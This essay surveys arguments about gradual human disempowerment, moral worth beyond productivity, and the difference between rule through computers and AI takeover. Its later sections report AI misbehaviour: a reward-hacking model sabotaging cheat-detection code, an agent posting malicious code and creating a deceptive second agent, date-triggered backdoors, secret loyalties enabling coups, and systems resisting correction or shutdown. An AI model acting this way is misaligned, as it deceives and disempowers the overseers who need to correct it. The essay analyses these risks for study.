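*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online, accepts that wages may disappear but argues that this would not make humanity poor or powerless. If machines do all the work and earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax away more than half of what they earned. People would still pay for films, news and games, so they would keep some control over culture.

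On this view, a small group of people will probably become extremely powerful. The notes estimate that all humans losing power, even though AI systems reliably do what their users want, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims. The question raised in the notes is how a few dozen leaders of states and companies, each with an honest and brilliant adviser, could all drift into losing everything.

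Duvenaud answers with the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Its members owned the land and had the political connections, yet manufacturers captured most of the new wealth. He adds that kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. These examples show that owners can lose their position without anyone planning it, but they are poor evidence for the worst outcome, because British landowners kept a veto over legislation until 1911 and many of their descendants are still rich.

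The dispute about owners hardly matters for most people, because they own so little. The poorer half of American households hold about 1% of the country's shares. Without wages, they would depend on government payments, and therefore on their votes.

Researchers disagree about how much those votes achieve. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States between 1981 and 2002 and found that average citizens' opinions had almost no independent effect after accounting for what rich people and organised interests wanted. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien later showed that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about nine tenths of these proposals, and that each group got its way about half the time on the rest. The data therefore do not show that votes are useless. They also do not show what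 votes would achieve on their own, because most of these voters also worked and paid taxes.

### AI advisers and resistance

Duvenaud calls AI that is loyal to its users the biggest reason for hope. Such a system could warn people that their influence was shrinking and help them organise. He says this may not be enough, because people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as governments did in 1914. He also thinks a government is unlikely to let everyone have an AI that will plan an effective protest against it, so citizens may get weaker versions than officials do.

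*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that cooperation should be fairly easy, because only a few states and companies matter and they deal with one another repeatedly. This is a reasonable argument about the leaders, but it is much less reassuring for citizens, since leaders who cooperate well could also agree to keep the public's AI weak.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly to scenarios in which feedback only makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that people react to what they expect a technology to do, and that their reaction can slow or reverse its spread. The expectation of very powerful AI might even cause a sudden social upheaval before the AI exists, just as a rumour can cause a sound bank to fail.

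His criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance. They argue that competition would punish countries that held back, and that AI would help states predict and stop unrest. But they offer no way to measure whether these pressures outweigh the opposition, and Duvenaud himself says it is not at all clear which would win. The argument does more to describe a possible path than to show that it is likely.

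### Where the evidence is thinnest

The last step, in which owners and rulers also lose control without any AI seizing power, has the least evidence. It rests on historical comparisons, such as with the English aristocracy. It would gain support if the legal owners of a largely automated company had accurate information and enough votes to change its policy, but repeatedly found that any change would ruin the company. Evidence that owners of such companies kept changing policy whenever they wanted would weaken it.

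There is more evidence on whether states neglect people they do not need, but most of it comes from autocracies with oil. Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money, and they expect the curse to take hold when budgets look like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's, where oil provides about 75% of revenue. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. In 2025 the American federal government still drew about five sixths of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, and less than a tenth from companies.

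Wages are a less reliable sign. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Good pay would therefore not prove that people were safe. The share of income going to workers in American businesses outside farming fell to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947, but the decline had started around 2000.

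Revenue figures can show only whether a state still needs its people. To learn whether it still serves them, researchers would have to compare democracies that come to rely on taxes from AI companies with similar ones that do not. If the democracies relying on AI taxes cut schools and benefits or made voting harder while their revenue was growing, that would strongly support Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because lack of money could not explain it.

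Ireland is a small, early example of a state that relies less on its people for revenue. Corporation tax grew from about a ninth of the state's tax revenue in 2014 to more than a quarter in 2023, and more than half of it comes from about ten mostly American companies. Irish governments spent much of the money on public services, and elections remained as competitive as before. But nearly everyone in Ireland who wanted a job had one, so the state still needed its people.

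## Whether a person's worth depends on use

The New Hampshire school district judged Timothy W. by what teaching him would achieve, while the appeals court asked only whether he was a disabled child. Anyone who calls a person a burden has chosen a standard like the district's, because they are weighing what that person takes from others against what that person gives, and ignoring everything else. Philosophers, judges and popes have defended other standards of worth, and a few AI researchers have defended one that would make all of humanity replaceable.

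| Source of worth | A person who produces nothing | A person who also cannot reason | A conscious, reasoning machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A cost | A cost | Worth what it produces |
| The capacity to reason and act morally | Full worth | Doubtful | Full worth |
| Being human | Full worth | Full worth | None on this ground |
| The capacity for welfare | Counts like anyone else | Counts, if able to feel | Counts, perhaps for much more |
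| Adding to the growth of intelligence | Little | Little | Possibly more than any human |

### Price and dignity

In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. An equivalent can replace something that has a price, but not something that has dignity. He put skill and hard work among the things with a market price, so even an excellent worker's usefulness has only a price. On this view, a worker who loses his job to a machine still has his dignity, even though his usefulness has lost its price.

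Kant's argument starts from the value of ordinary things. A loaf of bread is valuable only because somebody wants to eat it, so its value depends on beings who set themselves aims. If the value of these beings also depended on somebody wanting them, Kant thought, nothing would have value in its own right. He concluded that people must never treat one another merely as means. A restaurant owner may still use a cook who has agreed to the job and can leave it, because this doesn't treat the cook merely as a means.

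A sceptic can reply that perhaps nothing has value in its own right. A more practical difficulty is that Kant based dignity on the capacity to reason and follow a moral law, which newborn babies and some severely disabled people lack. Karl Binding relied on a similar point in 1920 when he claimed that such disabled people had no will for the state to respect. A Kantian who wants to protect both groups needs a further premise, for instance that dignity belongs to every member of a species whose members normally reason.

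### The hijacked aircraft

In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Federal Constitutional Court held that every person has dignity under German constitutional law, regardless of "physical or mental state, accomplishments or social status". The court also relied on the rule that the state may not turn a person into a mere object, which the jurist Günter Dürig had adapted from Kant in the 1950s.

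The case began in January 2003, when an armed man in a stolen light aircraft circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he could make a telephone call to the United States. He got his call and landed. Parliament then passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if somebody meant to kill people with it and nothing else could stop them. President Horst Köhler signed the law but urged the court to review it, according to DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* (2006). Six people who often flew brought a complaint against it.

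Suppose a hijacked plane with 100 passengers is heading for a building with 1,000 people inside. If the air force shoots the plane down, 100 innocent people die, and if it does not, 1,100 die. The passengers die either way, so anyone who only counts lives will shoot.

The court forbade it. The passengers cannot escape or influence what happens, and a state that kills them to save others uses them as a means. The judges then went through the arguments for shooting:

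- Passengers do not accept this risk by boarding, an idea the judges called an "entirely preposterous fiction".
- It makes no difference that they will soon die, because dignity does not depend on how long a person has left. People on the ground could seldom be certain of it anyway.
- Calling the passengers part of the weapon treats them as things.
- The state has a duty to protect the people in the building, but only by means that the constitution allows.

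The judges found that shooting down a plane with only hijackers on board would not violate the hijackers' dignity, since they could save themselves at any time by giving up their plan. The judges still struck down the whole provision, because the federal government had no power to use military weapons in this way.

According to Lepsius, a legal scholar, the court's answer to whether security may override individual lives was "definitely not". Many Germans disagree. In October 2016 a television channel broadcast Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror*, about a pilot who shoots down an airliner to save a full football stadium, and asked viewers for a verdict. About 87% of those who voted acquitted the pilot. The vote suggests that the principle depends more on judges than on public opinion, although acquitting one desperate pilot is different from authorizing ministers in advance to have airliners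 shot down.

The ruling also leaves many comparisons open. A government that sets a speed limit knows roughly how many people will die at each speed, but it does not choose anyone to kill for the benefit of the rest. The worker in the invented scoring example lost his job to machines and needed a reason for the public to support him, which a ban on killing would not have provided.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in February 2010 that human dignity, together with the constitution's commitment to a welfare state, entitles everyone in need to a minimum income. That income must cover some participation in social and cultural life as well as food and shelter. In 2019 the court allowed benefit offices to withhold up to 30% of the benefit from people who refused reasonable work, but struck down cuts of 60% or more. German law therefore lets officials put pressure on people who can work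 but refuse to, while people who cannot work keep the full minimum.

### From Guardini to Leo XIV

The Catholic priest and philosopher Romano Guardini doubted that respect for persons could last without religion. In *The Persistence of Christian Signs in a Secularized Society*, a passage from his book *The End of the Modern World*, Guardini (1950) argued that Europeans had learned what a person is from Christian revelation, but later claimed the idea as their own discovery, most famously in the French Revolution's Rights of Man, and gave up the faith behind it. He expected respect for the person to outlive that faith for a time and then fade. He thought people were already coming to see a person's value in "special talents or social position", and he took the Nazi years as an early sign of where this led.

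Germany since 1950 does not fit the prediction well. When the T4 killings began in 1939, about 95% of Germans belonged to a church. By 2022 fewer than half did, but the constitution had come to ban discrimination against disabled people. Guardini gave no date, so his defenders can say that the loss is still to come. They might also point to Denmark, where nearly all women who learn that a fetus has Down's syndrome end the pregnancy. Whether that counts as evidence depends on whether a fetus is a person, which is part of the dispute.

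Pope Francis made Guardini's book a main source for *Laudato Si'* (2015), his encyclical, or teaching letter, on the environment. The encyclical quotes the book eight times, according to the lecture *Downfall and new beginning* (Katholische Akademie in Bayern, 2023). Francis used the term "technocratic paradigm" for a way of thinking in which people face the world as if it were "something formless, completely open to manipulation". This resembles Heidegger's idea of stock kept ready for use, but Francis also blamed particular interests, including finance and firms that adopt every new technology for profit. He thought the same "use and throw away" logic led people to waste goods, force others to work and abandon old people who no longer served their interests.

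Francis wavered on whether people can escape this way of thinking. He called it "nowadays inconceivable" to use technology as a mere instrument, but a few paragraphs later he wrote that people have the freedom to limit and direct it, as when cooperatives of small producers choose less polluting methods. The second statement fits the history of the steamboat boiler better, because a legislature did redirect that technology.

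His successor, Leo XIV, applied the idea to AI in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial workers, and the Vatican published it ten days later, according to the Holy See Press Office. In it, he discusses the technocratic paradigm together with digital power and charges that once efficiency becomes the standard, people also use it to decide what they may discard.

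A hospital manager who compares two ambulance routes, for example, already knows what ambulances are for, so she can safely choose the more efficient route. But if efficiency is her only standard, she will have to judge patients by it too, and some of them will cost more than they can ever return. A reason to treat them anyway has to come from something other than efficiency. Horkheimer had made the same argument about aims in general, and Leo XIV makes it about people.

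These steps show that efficiency cannot be the only standard. None of them depends on theology, so a Kantian or a German judge can accept that conclusion. In *Re-enchanting the World*, a study of Francis's writings on the environment, O'Neill (2024) likewise criticizes the paradigm from within for relying on instrumental causes and reducing practical wisdom to technique.

Theology offers a reason for including everyone. CNS's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports that Cardinal Michael Czerny said at the encyclical's launch that human beings always exceed the sum of their achievements and data profiles, because God calls them to a fuller life. This reason covers newborn babies and patients with advanced dementia, whom Kant's argument leaves in doubt. Many unbelievers instead take the equal worth of all human beings as a starting point, as the German constitution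 does. Philosophers can fairly object that this leaves equality unexplained, but the religious explanation only helps people who share the religion.

Pope Francis called work a necessity and "part of the meaning of life on this earth", and thought financial help for the poor should always be provisional, whereas the American committee of 1964 had wanted a guaranteed income. On his account, if machines did nearly all paid work, people would keep their dignity but lose something they need, so he opposed replacing workers. But he defined work as any activity that changes existing reality, so someone who looks after a disabled relative or plants a garden is working even if nobody pays for it.

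### Welfare is not output

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, meaning how well lives go. Critics often suspect them of counting people as burdens. But Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of the school, argued that what matters about any creature is whether it can suffer. On this view, bread is good because somebody enjoys eating it, and an idle man's enjoyment counts as much as a baker's.

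Under a simple assumption, utilitarianism even favours the idle man. Suppose each person's welfare is the square root of yearly income. The owner of a machine has 90,000 and a neighbour who produces nothing has 10,000, so their welfare is 300 and 100, or 400 together. If they shared the income equally, each would have 50,000 and a welfare of about 224, or 447 together. A utilitarian would choose equal shares, provided that sharing did not reduce the total income. The usual worry is that it would, because people work less when others take part of what they earn, but this matters less as machines take over the work.

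Utilitarians protect individuals less firmly than Kantians do, because they think a large enough gain to others can outweigh any one person's loss. Most of them would shoot down the hijacked plane. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that parents may sometimes be justified in ending the life of a severely disabled newborn, partly because they might then have another child with better prospects. In 1989 protesters in Germany, many of them disabled, stopped several of his lectures and compared his views to the Nazi killings. Singer based his argument on expected happiness, not productivity, but the protesters could reasonably object that healthy people are poor judges of how happy a disabled person will be. When Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed people with moderate to serious disabilities in the 1990s, just over half described their quality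 of life as good or excellent.

### Minds that need less

A utilitarian has no reason to get rid of people who produce nothing, but might have reason to prefer beings who turn the same resources into more welfare. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection to utilitarianism in 1974 by imagining a "utility monster" that gains more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that engineers might one day build something like it. They assume that a suitably designed computer program could be conscious, which nobody has established.

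Shulman and Bostrom call a being superhumanly efficient at getting well-being from resources a "super-beneficiary", and they list nine ways a digital mind could become one. It could live on less, since it needs no house and never falls ill. It could run thousands of times faster than a brain and so fit many years of experience into a single year. Its designers could leave out boredom and most pain, which evolution gave humans for reasons unrelated to their happiness. It could also copy itself whenever hardware was available.

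If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it could support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life. Shulman and Bostrom write that a simple utilitarian would then give everything to the digital minds and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". On this view, people's welfare still counts, but the energy that sustains it would produce more welfare in digital minds, so only people's work could justify keeping them alive.

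People who reject utilitarianism would face a milder version of the problem. Suppose a state divides 1,000,000 equally among 100 people, so that each gets 10,000 and needs at least 5,000 to live. If 900 digital minds gain an equal claim, everyone gets 1,000, which may be plenty for a program but is too little for a human to live on. With one vote each, the digital minds would also outnumber the humans nine to one at the polls.

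The essay *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways in which machines could outweigh people. One machine might have a stronger claim than one human, or a great many machines with ordinary claims might outweigh humans by number. The difference matters for policy. A state could keep machines from outnumbering humans by limiting copies, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who could duplicate himself might have to share his vote with his duplicates. But limiting copies would not address a single being with a far stronger claim, which would challenge the belief that everyone counts equally.

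One response is that morality concerns making existing people happy and gives nobody a duty to create happy new ones. Humans would then have no obligation to build super-beneficiaries, and would have a reason not to if the new minds would harm them. Taken strictly, though, the same principle gives people no reason to protect the climate for generations who do not yet exist. It also does not solve the problem once the digital minds exist. A Kantian would grant dignity to any machine that could reason morally, but would deny that greater happiness gives it a right to anyone's life.

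Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. To a utilitarian who counts total welfare, this is almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Humans could still be very rich, because digital minds might vastly enlarge the economy. If it grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times the size of today's whole economy. The bargain would be hard to keep once humans were a tiny and much weaker minority. One suggestion is to design the new minds to want to keep it, but Shulman and Bostrom admit that engineering someone's consent in advance may be wrong in itself.

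### Welcoming successors

Some researchers think humans should be glad to make way for machines. Hans Moravec, the roboticist who suggested taxing robot industries to support people, called future machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that title. He argued that humans already pass on most of what matters to them through culture rather than genes, and that machines could carry that inheritance further than bodies can. He regarded these machines as humanity in a more powerful form and its best chance of a long future. He thought humans should give them every advantage, as parents do for their children, and step aside once humans could no longer contribute.

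Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on how machines learn from rewards, has made a similar case in talks and interviews since 2023. His argument has four steps:

1. No single authority runs the world, so nobody can impose a common policy on AI.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
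4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession by AI or AI-enhanced humans is inevitable. He describes it as part of the history of the universe, in which dust formed stars, planets produced life, and living things now design new minds. He says people can choose whether to see these minds as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear, and he recommends pride.

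The fourth step is doubtful within our own species, since the cleverest people seldom run countries. Sutton could answer that a much larger gap in intelligence, such as the one between humans and chimpanzees, has determined who controls the land. But even a correct forecast would not show that people should welcome the result, just as the inevitability of death does not show that doctors should stop treating patients.

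The comparison with children also has problems. Parents do not have to give up their homes for their children to flourish, and most would want to know that the children were happy. A machine might be far more intelligent than any human and feel nothing. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described such a future as a Disneyland without children, full of technical marvels with nobody to enjoy them. A utilitarian would count that succession as an almost total loss, however much the machines achieved.

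Leo XIV treats transhumanism, the hope of surpassing human limits by technology, as one of the narratives behind AI. In his view, whatever is truly "more than human" comes from God's grace. This reply persuades only believers, but there is also a secular objection. When Moravec asked people to step aside once they can no longer contribute, he judged the whole species by its usefulness, as Saint-Simon had judged dukes and bishops, but Saint-Simon wanted only to take away their power and income.

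## How rule through computers differs from machine takeover

Moravec and Sutton expected machines to replace humans in power and advised people to accept it. The fear of that outcome developed separately from the fear of rule by experts. It began with ideas about evolution, and for a century most of the people who wrote about it had little interest in how governments are run.

### From Butler to Good

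In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, describes machines as a new kingdom of life, which people breed by copying the useful ones and dropping the rest, much as natural selection does with animals. Butler expected humans to become to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". He thought the machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. The comparison became less comforting after tractors replaced horses. Butler ended by calling, not very seriously, for the destruction of every machine. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of a remote country accept a similar argument and scrap everything invented in the previous 271 years.

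Alan Turing cited the novel in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He expected machines that learned from experience to outstrip "our feeble powers" fairly soon. Because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, he thought people should expect them to take control at some stage. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another remark from that year, in which Turing supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He also suggested that a schoolmaster could teach such a machine using two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, and that the machine would learn to repeat whatever had led to pleasure.

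Wiener had told Dubarle's readers that a governing machine was too crude to rule by itself. By the end of the 1950s, a draughts program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) concluded that people might not understand a fast machine's strategy until long after it had finished, so they could have the power to stop it without knowing that they should. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because his legs send no signals about their position. Wiener wrote that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

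The British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added the idea of runaway improvement. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also mentioned in passing that the human race might become redundant. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had already written that the result might be utopia or extermination, and that it was important to give machines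 the aim of serving people.

### The argument in 2026

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), an article for Forbes Australia, reports that he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. By this he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes this definition and reports that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued at full speed.

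His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train models by rewarding high scores, which is Turing's pleasure key in a modern form.
2. A model can score highly by doing what people want or by fooling whoever grades it, and the grader cannot always tell which.
3. Training may therefore produce a system that pursues something other than what its developers intended.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody interferes, so such a system has a reason to avoid correction.
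5. Tests may not reveal this, because models can notice that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.
6. If the system is also much more capable than the people overseeing it, they will not be able to stop it.

An experiment at Anthropic supports the middle step of this argument. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, such as by making a test program stop early and report success. They then trained it on tasks from the company's real training, where cheating earned rewards. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this wider misbehaviour, although the model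 still cheated.

The researchers had planted the hints, and the model did not seize anything. Christiano's example was less artificial. According to Field, a Claude agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. When the software's maintainer obstructed it, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. The agent used deception to pursue an assigned task, which is much less than controlling a country.

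The last step depends on forecasts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. If only a superintelligence could take over, the 10% and one in three figures imply about a 30% chance that it would take over within the year once it exists. These are one well-informed person's judgments, and there are no past takeovers to check them against.

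### The two dangers side by side

| | Rule through computers | Machine takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds power | Rulers, owners or an office | AI systems |
| Whose aims the system serves | Those of whoever chose the objective | Its own, whatever training produced |
| Capability needed | Very little; Robodebt needed only division | Enough to defeat everyone who tries to stop it |
| Can it come slowly? | Yes, through many separate decisions | Possibly, but most warnings describe months or a few years |
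| What would prevent it | Elections, courts, appeals, officials who can refuse | Reliable ways to give machines the intended aims, good tests, stopping in time |

There is more evidence about rule through computers than about machine takeover because rule through computers doesn't require very capable machines. Governments have been making bad decisions with weak computers since the 1960s, so researchers can count the bombed hamlets and the false debts. They can't expect to study a takeover in the same way, because people might never regain control after the first complete one. Demanding the same kind of evidence for both is therefore unreasonable, but readers can fairly be less confident in the forecast of takeover.

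Gradual disempowerment fits neither column well, since people could lose their influence without any ruler or machine setting out to take it.

### Would an obedient machine remove the danger?

Suppose engineers built a perfectly obedient machine, one that does what its operator means rather than what he literally says, has no aims of its own, and always lets him switch it off. Almost by definition, such a machine could not take over unless its operator ordered it never to obey anyone again.

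Rule through computers would remain even if machines always obeyed people. An obedient machine would have averaged incomes for Robodebt and ranked asylum patients for T4 as readily as it would have found hospital beds. It might even make such rule worse by replacing officials who sometimes refuse orders or quietly undermine them, as some asylum doctors did under T4.

Replacing officials with software can weaken the protection against unlawful orders. Suppose a minister's unlawful order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, each of whom independently has a 5% chance of refusing or telling a newspaper. The chance that all 20 go along is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the order probably fails or becomes public. If software does the work of 18 of them, the chance that the remaining two go along is 0.95², or about 90%.

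Real officials do not decide independently, because they watch their colleagues, and most will obey an order that everyone around them obeys. T4 found the doctors, drivers and nurses it needed, so the example exaggerates how much a large staff protects people. But dictators have usually had to spend money and effort keeping their staff loyal, and they would not need to do so with obedient machines.

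Engineers could instead build a machine that refuses unlawful orders. That would restore some of the protection, but somebody would have to decide what the machine should refuse. If it acts on its own judgment of what is good for the country, its operators may be unable to correct it when that judgment is wrong. Refusing to take part is safer than acting independently to stop the minister, because it leaves the decision with people.

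### A coup with obedient soldiers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examined the most direct way of using such a machine in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they think advanced AI could end rulers' reliance on people, and they describe three ways for a small group to exploit this:

- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
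- Someone at an AI company builds a secret loyalty into its models, which then design their successors with the same loyalty, until the army buys one.
- A few people have sole use of the most capable systems, which plan their strategy, write their propaganda or break into the army's computers.

Human soldiers can refuse orders. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, though robots loyal to the plotters would have. The plotters had tanks in Moscow, but their coup collapsed within three days.

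Some experimental evidence supports the idea of secret loyalties. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told that it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. But a response triggered by a date is much simpler than a loyalty that survives several generations of models. A coup by robots would also require an army to buy the robots first, and legislatures could object at that fairly visible stage.

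A coup of this kind is the most extreme form of rule through computers, since the machines do exactly what a person wants. It could also turn into a machine takeover. Because most people would oppose the coup's leader, he would have trouble finding people to check his machines and would have to trust the machines. If they had aims of their own, they might help him take power because a human figurehead was useful to them, then discard him, all while he believed he was in charge.

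### Officials who cannot check the advice

Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) describes how machines could gain influence through advice rather than a takeover. Good expected intelligent machines to make useful political and economic suggestions, partly to make up for the unemployment they had caused. He joked that people would take the advice if it was sensible and came from "impressive status-acquiring boxes". Wiener had already warned in 1960 that a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. He thought clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their less intelligent Roman masters.

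A finance minister might receive her budget from a computer system that has been right for ten years. She has the authority to reject it, but she signs because she cannot follow the reasoning and the last two ministers who rejected such a budget caused a recession. This is technocracy if the system serves the aims that parliament gave it, and a takeover if the system has slowly begun to favour its own aims. She cannot tell which it is, because in both cases she sees only a budget that works.

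People outside the ministry would find it even harder to tell who is in control. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's warning that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people would not know whether the problem was the AI or a government or company abusing AI. If the machine had persuaded people to block changes to a harmful formula, trying to change it would no longer reveal who is in control.

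### A machine that faithfully counts people as a cost

Wiener's 1960 article also describes two machines that do exactly what their owners told them, without rebelling. A bottle factory set to maximise output makes so many bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games wins "on points" at the expense of everything the country cares about, including its survival. The factory's objective was badly chosen, and its owner could have stopped it if he had checked his warehouse.

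Officials who rule through a computer can lose control of it if it can protect its objective. Suppose an office tells a system to maximise its district's total of yearly scores (tax paid minus services used). The system predicts a total of 100 under this formula. The officials dislike the cuts it has made and plan to guarantee everyone a minimum of care, which would reduce the total to 60. Blocking the change would lower the total by only 10, to 90. The system therefore blocks it, because it is still maximising the total the officials asked for.

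Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) how a different design could avoid this. If a machine is uncertain about what its owner wants and treats his attempt to switch it off as evidence that it is doing harm, it has a reason to let him, as long as he usually judges well. Such a system would accept the guarantee of care. It would also accept an order to remove that guarantee, because it is designed to work out what the officials want rather than what the pensioner wants.

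The models of 2026 do not simply maximise one written formula, so the example is a warning about a type of system rather than a description of existing ones. It does show that the two worries can have the same starting point, because the officials had decided to treat people as a burden before the machine caused them any problems.

### What each side says about the other

Critics say that warnings of machine takeover distract from what governments and companies are doing now. When thousands of people signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the harms of AI "are real and present". They blamed the people and companies that deploy the systems, and thought talk of powerful digital minds hid the responsibility of those people and companies. Farrell and Shalizi's complaint about science fiction is similar.

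Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from present harms, in survey experiments published in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about AI threatening humanity became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it does not show how legislators divide their time, which is more limited than their capacity for concern, or what companies ask them for in private.

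Others object that people who worry about misuse wrongly assume that someone can control the machine. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would escape whoever built it, so it would be pointless to argue over which president or company should own it. Christiano is less certain, but Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises him as thinking that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

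This may be true of superintelligence, but rulers do not need it. Officials had enough control over the software behind Robodebt to keep it running for years, and a coup might need only systems that follow orders most of the time. The stronger version of the complaint is that if capabilities rise quickly, machines could be powerful enough to serve a dictator but too weak to replace him for only a short period. Nobody knows how short, and people living under the dictator would still need protection during it.

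### Where the remedies conflict

Some measures reduce both the danger of people ruling through computers and the danger of machines taking over. Auditors can use many of the same methods to check whether a model is secretly loyal to its maker and whether it has aims of its own. Records of what AI systems do inside a company help expose scheming by executives or by the systems themselves.

Central control is much harder to judge. Good wanted there to be eventually only one of his "oracles", under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. Fewer projects mean fewer chances of losing control and less pressure to hurry. But whoever captures the only project faces no rival, so Davidson and his colleagues warn against concentrating the most capable systems in a single project.

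The choice between one AI project and several depends on probabilities that nobody knows. In an invented example, the chance that someone uses AI to seize the state is 10% with a single project but 1% with five rival projects, because the other four could resist.

| Chance that any one project loses control of its AI | Either disaster, five projects | Either disaster, one project |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.5% | 11.8% |
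| 5% | 23.4% | 14.5% |

At 2% the rivals are slightly safer, and at 5% the single project is much safer. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore want opposite policies because one trusts the engineers more. The table also treats the two disasters as independent and equally bad, and many people would dispute that they are equally bad.

Security raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. According to Constantin, Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take months and possibly a year. Otherwise, he argues, a company that later slowed down for safety would lose its lead to whoever had stolen its methods. The usual way to prevent theft is to let fewer people see the models and the code. But if those people include an executive who wants a model to be secretly loyal to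 them, fewer colleagues would be able to notice. Companies can reduce this risk by giving outside auditors access and requiring several people to approve any change to a model, though a spy could recruit any of the people added.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stops a government or company from keeping that model to itself, but nobody can recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. An emergency power to shut down AI systems would help against a machine that resisted its operators. But a president could also use it to switch off the systems of newspapers and opposition parties while keeping his own running, unless a court or legislature had to approve each use within days.
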